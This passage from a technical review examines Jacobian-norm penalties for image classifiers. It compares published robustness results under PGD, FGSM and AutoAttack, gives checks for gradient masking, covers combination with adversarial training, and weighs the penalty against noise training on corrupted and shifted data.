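Wu and Li give exact PGD accuracies for networks trained with a penalty alone. They trained a five-layer fully connected ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. For L2 attacks, they used the ordinary Jacobian penalty. For L-infinity attacks, they penalized the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, following their theory. In the table, λ is the total weight on the penalty.

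| Attack | Penalty | λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, size 0.5 | None | 0 | 89.5% | 69.2% |
| L2, size 0.5 | Squared Frobenius norm | 0.01 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| L2, size 0.5 | Squared Frobenius norm | 0.1 | 93.6% | 87.6% |
| L-infinity, size 0.03 | None | 0 | 89.5% | 70.3% |
| L-infinity, size 0.03 | Sum of absolute values | 0.001 | 92.7% | 87.2% |
| L-infinity, size 0.03 | Sum of absolute values | 0.005 | 92.8% | 88.7% |

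Part of the improvement in robust accuracy came from better clean accuracy, which is common with so few training images. But the penalty also reduced the accuracy lost to each attack. The L2 attack lowered accuracy by 20.3 points without the penalty and by 6.0 points with the stronger penalty. For the L-infinity attack, the loss fell from 19.2 to 4.1 points.

Most of the benefit came from a fairly weak penalty. At λ = 0.01, the average squared Frobenius norm fell from 1,280 to 10.3, and robust accuracy rose by 17.5 points. Raising λ to 0.1 cut the squared norm by another 70%, to 3.1, but added less than a point to robust accuracy.

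The strongest penalties in the table are also only a fifth or a sixth of the strength required by the approximate upper bound on the adversarial loss. Still, in the one setting that Wu and Li plot, the loss under PGD stayed below the regularized loss throughout training.

The L-infinity size of 0.03 is close to 8/255, but MNIST is much easier than color photographs. Its digits are mostly black and white, so they stay easy to recognize after small changes to each pixel, and the usual test size for MNIST is 0.3. At 0.03, even the undefended network kept 70.3% accuracy.

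The L-infinity results don't measure the Frobenius penalty, and Wu and Li didn't test the two penalties under the same attack, so it isn't clear whether matching the norm to the attack made any difference. They also didn't compare against adversarial training.

### Four norms on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* compares penalties on four norms of the Jacobian, using a wide residual network trained with data augmentation. The attacks are FGSM and two-step PGD, both with an L-infinity perturbation size of 2/255.

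The paper's new penalty uses the two-to-infinity norm, which is the length of a matrix's longest row. The paper writes the Jacobian with one row per pixel and one column per class. This report's J is the transpose, so here the norm is the length of the longest column. It measures how strongly the most influential input value affects all the logits together. In the toy classifier from the first section, the columns of J are (2, −2), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first pixel's column is the longest, so the norm is √8, or about 2.83.

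The table shows accuracy on Tiny ImageNet under PGD, averaged over three runs, with the reported variation. It also gives the number of Jacobian products each estimate uses.

| Penalty | Jacobian products | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2% ± 0.1 |
| Frobenius | 1 | 20.7% ± 0.5 |
| Spectral | 3 | 20.0% ± 0.5 |
| Infinity | 3 | 19.7% ± 1.0 |
| Two-to-infinity | 5 | 23.4% ± 0.7 |

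The Frobenius penalty's gain of half a point is within the noise. Under FGSM, the penalty raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 30.4% to 31.1% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 24.4% to 23.5%. The spectral penalty did no better, despite its stronger theoretical case. Only the two-to-infinity penalty had a clear though modest effect, raising accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 from 11.7% to 14.5%.

These results don't necessarily contradict the doubled and tripled distances reported in 2018 and 2019. If a tiny perturbation fools an undefended network, doubling the distance needed to fool it can still leave most images vulnerable to a 2/255 attack.

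The penalty may also have been too weak. The paper's training settings omit λ for all four norms, and its results omit the size of the Jacobian after training. The Frobenius penalty barely changed clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, as we would expect if λ was small. Without a sweep over λ like those by Jakubovitz and Giryes and by Hoffman and colleagues, we can't tell whether a stronger Frobenius penalty would have helped, or how much it would have reduced accuracy.

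For the same reason, the comparison doesn't establish that the two-to-infinity norm is the best one to penalize. The norm also isn't the natural match for these attacks. It gives the worst first-order change in the logits when an attacker has a fixed limit on the total size of the pixel changes and can put all of the change into one pixel, whereas FGSM and PGD with an L-infinity limit change many pixels slightly.

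The attacks changed each pixel by at most 2/255. An attacker allowed changes of up to 8/255 could use the same perturbations, so the networks' robust accuracy at 8/255 can't be higher than their accuracy under these attacks. For the network with the Frobenius penalty, this upper limit is 20.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 23.5% on CIFAR-100.

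## Stronger attacks and combination with adversarial training

PGD, DeepFool and most other attacks follow gradients, and the Jacobian penalty changes those gradients directly. A penalized network may therefore resist an attack through gradient masking alone, even though its decision boundaries are no further from the images than before.

### Checks for gradient masking

Small gradients alone do little to stop FGSM or PGD. With an L-infinity limit, both use only the sign of each gradient entry, so making the gradient a hundred times smaller doesn't change the step unless the entries round to zero. The attacks fail when the gradient is zero, or when it points in a direction that raises the loss only very close to the image.

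The threshold network from the section on contractive classifiers is an example. Its output is 1 at x = 0.11 and 0 at x = 0, but its derivative at 0.11 is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves. If the attack may change x by up to 0.11 and starts at a random point between 0 and 0.22 instead, it has a 45% chance of landing on the slope below 0.1, which leads it to the boundary. One random start fails 55% of the time, but ten starts all fail only 0.2% of the time.

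Each of the following checks rules out one way in which an attack can fail on a fragile network.

| Check | What it rules out if accuracy holds up |
|---|---|
| More attack steps | The attack stopped too early |
| More random restarts | The attack started on a flat part of the loss |
| A loss computed from the logits | The cross-entropy gradient vanished because the network was too confident |
| Perturbations transferred from another network | The network's own gradients point the wrong way |
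| An attack that uses no gradients | The gradients are zero or misleading |

Accuracy should also fall as the allowed perturbation grows, and reach zero when there is no limit, because the attack could then turn every image plain grey. If accuracy doesn't fall this way, the attack isn't working. AutoAttack covers several of these checks. It includes a gradient-free attack and an attack that uses a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. Passing every check doesn't rule out that an untried attack would succeed.

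### Masking measurements on penalized networks

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, considered Jacobian regularization a prime candidate for gradient masking because it minimizes gradients directly. The study trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with Jakubovitz and Giryes's penalty at three strengths and compared these networks with other defenses. The table gives accuracies for L-infinity perturbations of size 8/255. The SPSA attack estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs, without backpropagation.

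| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5% | 12.0% | 4.5% | 18% | 4.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.5 | 71.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 19% | 6.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 22% | 10.0% |
| FGSM adversarial training, size 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| PGD adversarial training, size 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% |

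The FGSM-trained network clearly masks its gradients. It classified 77% of images correctly under FGSM but none under PGD, and its accuracy under FGSM rose to 88.5% when the perturbation size doubled. The penalized networks show no such signs. PGD lowered their accuracy more than FGSM did, SPSA lowered it less than PGD did, and unlimited PGD reduced it to zero. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at most three points more than PGD did. Gomes didn't classify any of the three as masking its gradients.

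Gomes also tested how well the gradient at the image predicts the direction of a longer attack by measuring the cosine similarity between FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations. The average was 0.06 for the ordinary network and 0.72 after PGD training. For the penalized networks it rose with λ from 0.58 to 0.67, so the penalty made the gradients more informative instead of masking the decision boundary. However, a low similarity doesn't prove masking, since the ordinary network scored about the same as the FGSM-trained one.

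The penalized networks weren't very robust. With λ = 1, the network was nearly as accurate on clean images as the PGD-trained one, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 10.0%, compared with 27.5% for the PGD-trained network. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 test images, but the difference is still far too large to be chance. The loss of clean accuracy is harder to interpret because Gomes doesn't give the number of epochs for the penalized networks, and an unpenalized network trained for only 20 epochs reached just 81.5%.

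Le, Tariq and Woo (2023), in *OTJR*, also report AutoAttack results at 8/255 for the projected penalty alone. Accuracy was 20.5% on CIFAR-10 and 8.1% on CIFAR-100, both with a wide residual network, and 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet with a smaller network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 9.4% under 20 steps of PGD, only slightly higher than under AutoAttack, and 23.5% under a gradient-free attack. These results again suggest that the penalty doesn't mask gradients but protects poorly against perturbations of this size. PGD adversarial training gave 23.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 9.0% on Tiny ImageNet.

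On CIFAR-10, the average loss gradient at clean images was a third smaller with the penalty than with PGD training, although PGD training gives much more robustness. Gradient size at clean images is therefore a poor guide to which of two defenses is stronger.

### Adding mild adversarial training

Jakubovitz and Giryes combined their penalty with adversarial training and measured the relative DeepFool distance again.

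| Dataset | Adversarial training | Jacobian penalty | Both | Clean accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.224 | 0.342 | 0.363 | 98.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0123 | 0.0342 | 0.0603 | 88.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0123 | 0.0155 | 0.0334 | 60.38% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone increased the distance by only 0.0002 from the undefended network's 0.0121, but combining it with the Jacobian penalty increased the distance by 0.0261 over the penalty alone. Similarly, adding adversarial training to Cross-Lipschitz regularization increased the distance from 0.0208 to 0.0404.

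One possible explanation is that the penalty made the adversarial training stronger. On MNIST, Jakubovitz and Giryes trained on DeepFool images, which lie just beyond the decision boundary. If they did the same on CIFAR-10, the penalty would have pushed the boundary away and so lengthened the training perturbations almost threefold. PGD training with a perturbation limit of 8/255 wouldn't benefit in this way, because that limit doesn't depend on where the boundary is.

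The gain on MNIST is less certain. As the share of altered images rose from 10% to 50%, the distance with both defenses varied between 0.343 and 0.371 with no clear trend. The lowest of these distances was barely larger than the distance with the penalty alone. Adding adversarial training also barely changed the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm at clean images, which was 0.0315 with the penalty alone and 0.0301 with both defenses.

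Hoffman and colleagues added the penalty to their mild FGSM training. On MNIST, the combination was more robust than either defense alone against both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, the penalty still helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the PGD results were mixed for perturbations large enough to cause many misclassifications.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this may be an artifact of PGD, whose simple search overestimates the distance to the nearest boundary. Because the penalty simplifies the loss surface, PGD would overestimate the distance less for the penalized network, which would hide part of its advantage. Gomes's cosine similarities fit this explanation, since they show that the penalty makes the first gradient step a better guide to the later ones. But Hoffman and colleagues didn't test the explanation, for example by running PGD with more restarts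 to see whether the penalty's advantage returned.

### Shaping the gradient instead of shrinking it

Adversarially trained networks often have loss gradients that look like faint versions of the input image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) asked in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* whether training a network to have image-like gradients would make it robust. Their method, JARN, uses the loss gradient instead of the C-by-D matrix J, although they call that gradient the Jacobian.

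JARN trains the classifier alongside a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish real images from the classifier's gradients. A small extra layer converts each gradient to the range of pixel values before the discriminator receives it. The classifier learns to classify correctly and to produce gradients that the discriminator labels as real images. This objective does not directly penalize large gradients, because the extra layer can rescale them.

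Their theoretical argument relies on an upper bound on the fooling distance, like the one in the previous section. The bound rises as the gradient of the difference between the two largest logits aligns better with the image, but a higher upper bound doesn't guarantee a larger distance. The discriminator also accepts any natural-looking picture, so a gradient resembling a different training image would pass equally well.

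On CIFAR-10, Chan and colleagues tested wide residual networks with attacks of L-infinity size 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise on the images | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 95.7% | 28.3% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| FGSM adversarial training | 91.7% | 94.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
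| JARN with FGSM adversarial training | 84.8% | 65.7% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| PGD adversarial training, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

JARN also adds uniform noise to its training images, and the noise alone accounts for about half of its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. JARN's accuracy fell by 12 points between 10 and 20 steps, so a longer attack would probably lower it further. The network had 17.4% accuracy against PGD perturbations made for another JARN network, and 15.5% against those made with its own gradients. Chan and colleagues take the transferred attack's slightly lower success as evidence against gradient masking. However, an attack with full access to the network should usually do much better than a transferred one, so the small difference may mean that the 20-step attack was too weak.

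Combined with FGSM training, JARN slightly outperformed seven-step PGD training and took 294 seconds per epoch instead of 704. But its lead shrank from 4.5 points against a 10-step attack to 0.8 against a 20-step attack, and a longer attack might reverse it. Chan and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results.

They also don't include a control with FGSM training and uniform noise but no JARN, so the noise alone might have prevented the collapse to 0%. Gomes tested a published CIFAR-10 network trained with single FGSM steps from random starting points, without any shaping of its gradients, and it kept 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

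### Optimal transport and PGD training

Le and colleagues combined a Jacobian penalty with full-strength adversarial training, using ten PGD steps of size up to 8/255. They also added a term from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. For each batch, their method, OTJR, works as follows:

1. Compute the logits of the clean images and of the images altered by PGD.
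2. Draw K random unit vectors in the space of logits, and project both sets of logits onto each vector. Every image then has one clean and one altered number per vector.
3. For each vector, sort the two sets of numbers and match them by rank. The total distance between matched numbers, added up over all K vectors, is the sliced Wasserstein term.
4. For each altered image, multiply each vector by the shift needed to reach the matched number, and add up the results. Rescaling the sum to length 1 gives a direction σ.
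5. Penalize ‖σᵀJ‖², with J evaluated at the clean image.

The full loss is the cross-entropy on the altered images, plus λ_J times the Jacobian term and λ_SW times the transport term.

Suppose the logits of two clean images project onto one vector at 1.0 and 0.4, and those of their altered versions project at 0.2 and 0.9, respectively. Matching by rank moves 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.9 to 1.0, so each altered image moves towards the other image's clean value. The direction σ therefore doesn't necessarily lead an altered image back to its own clean logits.

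The Jacobian term has the same form as the projected penalty, with σ in place of a random vector. It concentrates on the direction in which the attack appears to have moved the logits, so its average isn't proportional to the squared Frobenius norm. The term uses J at the clean image, and Jakubovitz and Giryes got better results there than at altered images.

An ablation on CIFAR-100 tests the two added terms separately. It also includes TRADES, a form of adversarial training that fits the clean images and penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and altered images. The L2 attack is PGD with a perturbation size of 128/255, or about 0.5.

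| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean | L2 PGD | AutoAttack, L-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected penalty alone | 66.6% | 37.8% | 8.1% |
| PGD | 59.8% | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| TRADES | 57.5% | 35.9% | 27.2% |
| PGD with transport term | 57.7% | 31.4% | 24.4% |
| PGD with transport and Jacobian terms | 58.2% | 43.1% | 28.4% |

The Jacobian term raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.0 points on CIFAR-100, but by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 (from 52.0% to 52.6%) and 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet (from 8.7% to 8.9%). Ordinary PGD training reached 9.0% on Tiny ImageNet, as good as the full method, though its clean accuracy was four points lower. On CIFAR-100, the full method took 18.0 minutes per epoch, compared with 12.3 for PGD training.

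The CIFAR-10 gain is larger than the reported variation between runs, but no larger than the effect of small changes to other settings. In a separate sweep, raising λ_SW from 64 to 72 also added 0.6 points. Strengthening the Jacobian term by raising λ_J from 0.002 to 0.05 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.4% to 52.0%.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain OTJR's results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 55.4% after 20 PGD steps and 55.1% after 50, and it fell to zero when the perturbation size reached 128/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was less than three points lower than under PGD.

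Le and colleagues also combined the random-projection Jacobian penalty with SAT, another adversarial training method based on optimal transport. The combination was slightly less robust than OTJR on CIFAR-10 and much less robust on CIFAR-100, where they say the penalty made SAT harder to train. They don't report results for the penalty with ordinary PGD training, which would most directly test whether the two defenses are more robust together than either is alone.

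So far, the penalty has clearly improved only weak adversarial training. When added to PGD training, it increases L-infinity robustness only slightly on two of three datasets, and the four-point gain on CIFAR-100 comes from penalizing selected directions rather than the whole Jacobian.

The Jacobian term made a much larger difference to L2 robustness, which the L-infinity training didn't target. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy under L2 PGD by 11.8 points with almost no change in clean accuracy. Even the projected penalty alone did better than PGD training under this attack, although much of its lead came from higher clean accuracy. A Frobenius penalty might therefore help when a network trained against L-infinity attacks also has to resist L2 attacks. This evidence comes from a 20-step PGD attack, and an L2 version of AutoAttack would be a better test.

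## Tests with noise, corruptions and shifted data

Among natural perturbations, the Jacobian penalty has helped against independent pixel noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not visibly on ImageNet. There is much less evidence about blur, weather and data from another source. Training on noisy images is simpler and did about as well in the few direct comparisons.

### Independent pixel noise

Hoffman and colleagues trained networks on clean images, then added Gaussian noise to every pixel of the test images and clipped the results to the range from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the network with the Jacobian penalty kept its accuracy better than networks with weight decay or dropout. The penalty also improved robustness to noise on CIFAR-10, in both a small convolutional network and ResNet-18. Hoffman and colleagues published these results only as curves.

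The MNIST comparison is somewhat biased toward the penalty, because Hoffman and colleagues tuned λ partly on this kind of noise but took the strengths of weight decay and dropout from reference implementations. The gain on CIFAR-10, where they tuned nothing, is better evidence for the penalty.

Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller benefit in a later test, reported in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*. They added the same kind of noise to Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), and measured how far accuracy fell for networks trained with the projected penalty, two spectral-norm penalties, weight decay and no regularizer. The drops in accuracy differed little between networks, though the network with the projected penalty started from a higher clean accuracy, 96.39% against 94.36% on KMNIST and 91.00%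 against 90.35% on Fashion-MNIST.

Johansson and colleagues chose each regularizer's strength, λ, by its loss rather than its robustness to noise. This can favor a weaker penalty, which may explain why their result differs from the earlier one.

They also searched in random directions around each test image for the nearest point with a different predicted class. The Frobenius penalty increased this distance on Fashion-MNIST, but on KMNIST all the regularizers gave similar distances, including weight decay, which protected the network poorly against PGD. A random search rarely finds the worst direction, so these distances are a better guide to robustness against noise than against attacks.

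### The missing gain on ImageNet

Hoffman and colleagues tried three values of the penalty weight λ on ImageNet, and none visibly improved ResNet-18's accuracy under noise, although the penalty did help against attacks. They suggest the network already resists noise well without the penalty, but they leave the question open.

This explanation is compatible with the first-order theory. The noise identity implies that a smaller Jacobian norm means smaller changes in the logits, but accuracy improves only if those changes were causing errors. Suppose there is one wrong class, at a first-order fooling distance d. Noise with standard deviation s at every pixel also has standard deviation s along the direction toward the boundary. It therefore changes the prediction with probability Φ(−d/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

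| Noise level | Error at distance d | Error at distance 2d |
|---|---|---|
| s = d/3 | 0.13% | less than 0.0001% |
| s = d | 16% | 2.3% |

Doubling the fooling distance means an attacker needs a perturbation twice as long, but with weak noise it prevents only about one misclassification per thousand images. The gain should be easy to see with stronger noise.

However, the linear approximation may not hold for noise that strong. Noise with s = d has an L2 length of about d√D, which is 28 times the fooling distance on MNIST, 55 times on CIFAR-10 and 388 times on ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 input values. Many ReLU units are likely to switch on or off over such a distance, in which case the Jacobian at the original image gives little information about the network's response to the noise. This could explain the missing gain even if ResNet-18 isn't especially robust to noise.

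A weak penalty is a less likely explanation, because the largest λ on ImageNet was enough to improve robustness to attacks, even though it was a tenth of the value used on the smaller datasets. Measuring how much weak noise changes the logits, relative to the logit gap, would help separate these explanations. With only one network for each λ, a small gain could also have gone unnoticed.

### Digits from another source

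Hoffman and colleagues also tested their MNIST networks on USPS, a separate collection of handwritten digits. They enlarged its 2,007 test images from 16-by-16 to 28-by-28 pixels and did not train the networks further. The accuracy intervals below are their 95% confidence intervals over five runs. The intervals for the gains are calculated from these, assuming the runs were independent.

| Regularizer | Accuracy on USPS | Gain over no regularizer |
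|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% ± 0.7 | – |
| Jacobian penalty | 81.3% ± 0.9 | 0.9 points (−0.2 to 2.0) |
| Dropout | 81.9% ± 1.4 | 1.5 points (−0.1 to 3.1) |
| Weight decay | 83.3% ± 0.8 | 2.9 points (1.8 to 4.0) |
| All three | 85.7% ± 1.0 | 5.3 points (4.1 to 6.5) |

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that every regularizer increases accuracy, though they call the evidence preliminary. The result for the Jacobian penalty alone is also consistent with no gain. Weight decay beat the penalty by 2.0 points (interval about 0.8 to 3.2), even though the network trained with weight decay had a Jacobian norm four times as large on MNIST. Something other than a smaller Jacobian evidently mattered more for this change of data.

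The combined gain from weight decay, dropout and the Jacobian penalty equals the sum of their separate gains. This is consistent with a small contribution from the penalty, but there was no network with only weight decay and dropout to confirm it. Sokolić and colleagues' gain of 1.7 points on hand gestures from new people provides similarly modest support.

Penalizing selected directions may work better when the cause of the shift is known. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) penalizes a classifier's sensitivity mainly along latent features that act as shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Even a weak penalty improved accuracy on shifted data.

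### Blur, weather and compression

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are the usual benchmarks for structured corruptions. They contain the CIFAR-10 test images and ImageNet validation images altered by several kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion at five levels of severity. There appear to be no published results for the full Jacobian penalty on either benchmark.

The theory gives little reason to expect a large benefit, partly because these changes are so big. Adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image is a change of L2 length 5.5, about eleven times the size of the L2 attacks in the previous section. Blur can be similarly large. Suppose an image is black on the left and white on the right, and a blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two horizontal neighbors. The values in the two columns next to the edge change by a third. With 32 rows and three color channels,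 192 values change, which gives an L2 length of √192/3, or 4.6. Both changes are much larger than the fooling-distance bound of 1.41 in the earlier example.

The effect of a perturbation also depends on its direction. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 changes each logit, to first order, by 0.1 times the sum of its derivatives. If all 3,072 derivatives of a logit are 0.01, their squares add up to only 0.31, but the logit changes by 3.1. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would typically change it by 0.055. If half the derivatives were −0.01 instead, the Jacobian penalty would be the same, but brightening would have no effect to first order.

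*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) used random projection to estimate the Jacobian norms of many CIFAR-10 networks trained without the penalty. The networks had three architectures, and different pruning methods had removed between 50% and 95% of their weights. The norm rarely predicted accuracy on corrupted images or on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. However, among networks pruned by repeatedly removing weights and retraining from an earlier point, those with smaller norms tended to be more accurate on medium-frequency corruptions such as blur and pixelation. The comparison didn't adjust the norms for the logit gap, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of training with the penalty.

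A corruption's frequency describes how quickly it varies across the image. Brightness and contrast are low-frequency corruptions, while independent pixel noise has much more high-frequency content. In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks with JaFR, a regularizer that increases the low-frequency part of the loss gradient relative to the high-frequency part, without directly penalizing the gradient's size. The table shows accuracy on some of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

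| Corruption | Ordinary training | JaFR | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 93.1% | 79.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7% | 54.3% | 75.2% |
| Glass blur | 50.2% | 55.1% | 73.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 73.4% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| JPEG compression | 77.8% | 79.6% | 77.6% |
| Brightness | 91.6% | 91.5% | 76.0% |
| Fog | 86.2% | 86.6% | 56.4% |
| Contrast | 75.1% | 73.5% | 41.2% |

JaFR improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 corruptions, with the largest gains on noise and glass blur. PGD training improved robustness to noise far more, but it lowered accuracy by 30 points on fog and 34 on contrast, compared with 14 on clean images. Making a model robust to small perturbations can therefore make it much more fragile to large, smooth ones.

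The Jacobian penalty might have a milder version of the same side effect. The penalty weights every pixel direction equally, but natural images vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones. As in the linear autoencoder example, a network could lower the penalty without hurting its performance much by ignoring directions in which the data vary little. It would then rely more on low frequencies.

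Regularizers that target particular frequencies change which corruptions a network resists. In the ImageNet-C experiments of *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), networks trained to rely on low frequencies were the most robust to blur, while networks trained to use a broad range of frequencies did well on weather and digital corruptions.

### Training on noisy images instead

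Adding fresh noise to each training image at every step is an alternative to the penalty that needs no extra backward pass. Independent Gaussian noise treats all pixel directions equally, as the Frobenius penalty does. However, the penalty uses only the derivatives at the image itself, while the noise trains the network on points away from it. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise moves an MNIST image by about 2.8 in L2.

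The threshold network from the section on contractive classifiers has zero Jacobian penalty at x = 0.11, despite the steep slope nearby. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves x below 0.1, where the output starts to fall, in 46% of draws, so the nearby boundary affects the training loss.

Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, tried to combine the two methods. They show that, for a squared-error loss and an output F with target y, small noise of variance s² adds approximately

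s² [ ‖J‖² + (F − y) trace(H) ],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. The second term can be negative, in which case it rewards curvature. They propose calculating the Jacobian penalty at a noisy copy of the image instead. This adds a term of about λs²‖H‖_F², which discourages curvature without computing H. (Their printed coefficient is twice as large.) The choice of λ then sets the penalty on the slope, and s sets how much curvature counts relative to it. In a ReLU network H is zero almost everywhere, but the noisy copies still extend the penalty to neighboring linear regions.

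The comparison covered MNIST, a black-and-white version of MNIST, and USPS. USPS was used for both training and testing, so this was not a test on shifted data. The penalty was on the outputs after a sigmoid, not the logits.

| Training | MNIST test error | Black-and-white MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Weight decay | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.6% |
| Input noise | 1.33% | 1.7% | 4.85% |
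| Jacobian penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and Jacobian penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.6% |

On MNIST, networks trained with input noise and with the penalty differed by two errors on 10,000 test images. Using both removed another 12 errors, and the combined network was also the most robust when Rifai and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test images. They don't report how much the results varied between runs, so the advantage of combining the methods is uncertain. Gu and Rigazio's comparison, described earlier, also found little difference between noise and a layer-wise penalty.

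The penalty also showed no clear advantage in two comparisons outside classification. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) trained networks to remove noise from grayscale photographs. The projected penalty made them about as robust to worst-case perturbations as extra input noise did, but it took more computation and gave slightly worse results on unattacked images. In *Training Image Derivatives* (2023), a variant of Jacobian regularization did worse than the best Gaussian noise training, though the paper gives no detailed results. The correct output in that task changes slightly with the image, so the derivatives should not all be pushed to zero.

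The networks trained with noise in *Training Image Derivatives* overfitted to the training noise level, and their errors rose on clean images and at other noise levels. The benefit of noise training also depends heavily on the type of corruption. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on Gaussian and impulse noise, while AugMix, which mixes several image transformations, worked better on contrast changes and defocus blur.

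*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports mean corruption error on CIFAR-10-C, which measures a network's errors relative to those of an ordinarily trained network. The ordinary network scores 100, and lower is better. Gaussian noise training scored 98, adversarial training 108, and AutoAugment, a learned set of image transformations, 64. If the Jacobian penalty acts like independent noise, we should expect it to improve the overall score only slightly too.

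Training on more varied noise can improve robustness more. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, found that training on a combination of random perturbations bounded in different Lp norms significantly improved robustness to corruptions.

The noise can also resemble the changes a network will meet in use. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) adds realistic artifacts to brain recordings. For noise with covariance matrix Σ and a squared-error loss, the leading penalty is

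trace(J Σ Jᵀ),

so the directions in which the noise varies most count most. A random brightness shift, equal at every pixel, penalizes the squared sum of each logit's derivatives. In the example with 3,072 derivatives of 0.01, this is 3,072 times as large as the penalty from independent noise with the same variance per pixel.

The projected penalty could target the same directions with one backward pass. If g is the gradient of the random weighted sum of logits, gᵀΣg is an unbiased estimate of trace(J Σ Jᵀ). For brightness shifts, the penalty would square the sum of g's entries instead of summing their squares. But the penalty would still constrain the Jacobian only at the training images, whereas noise training can use shifts as large as those expected in practice.
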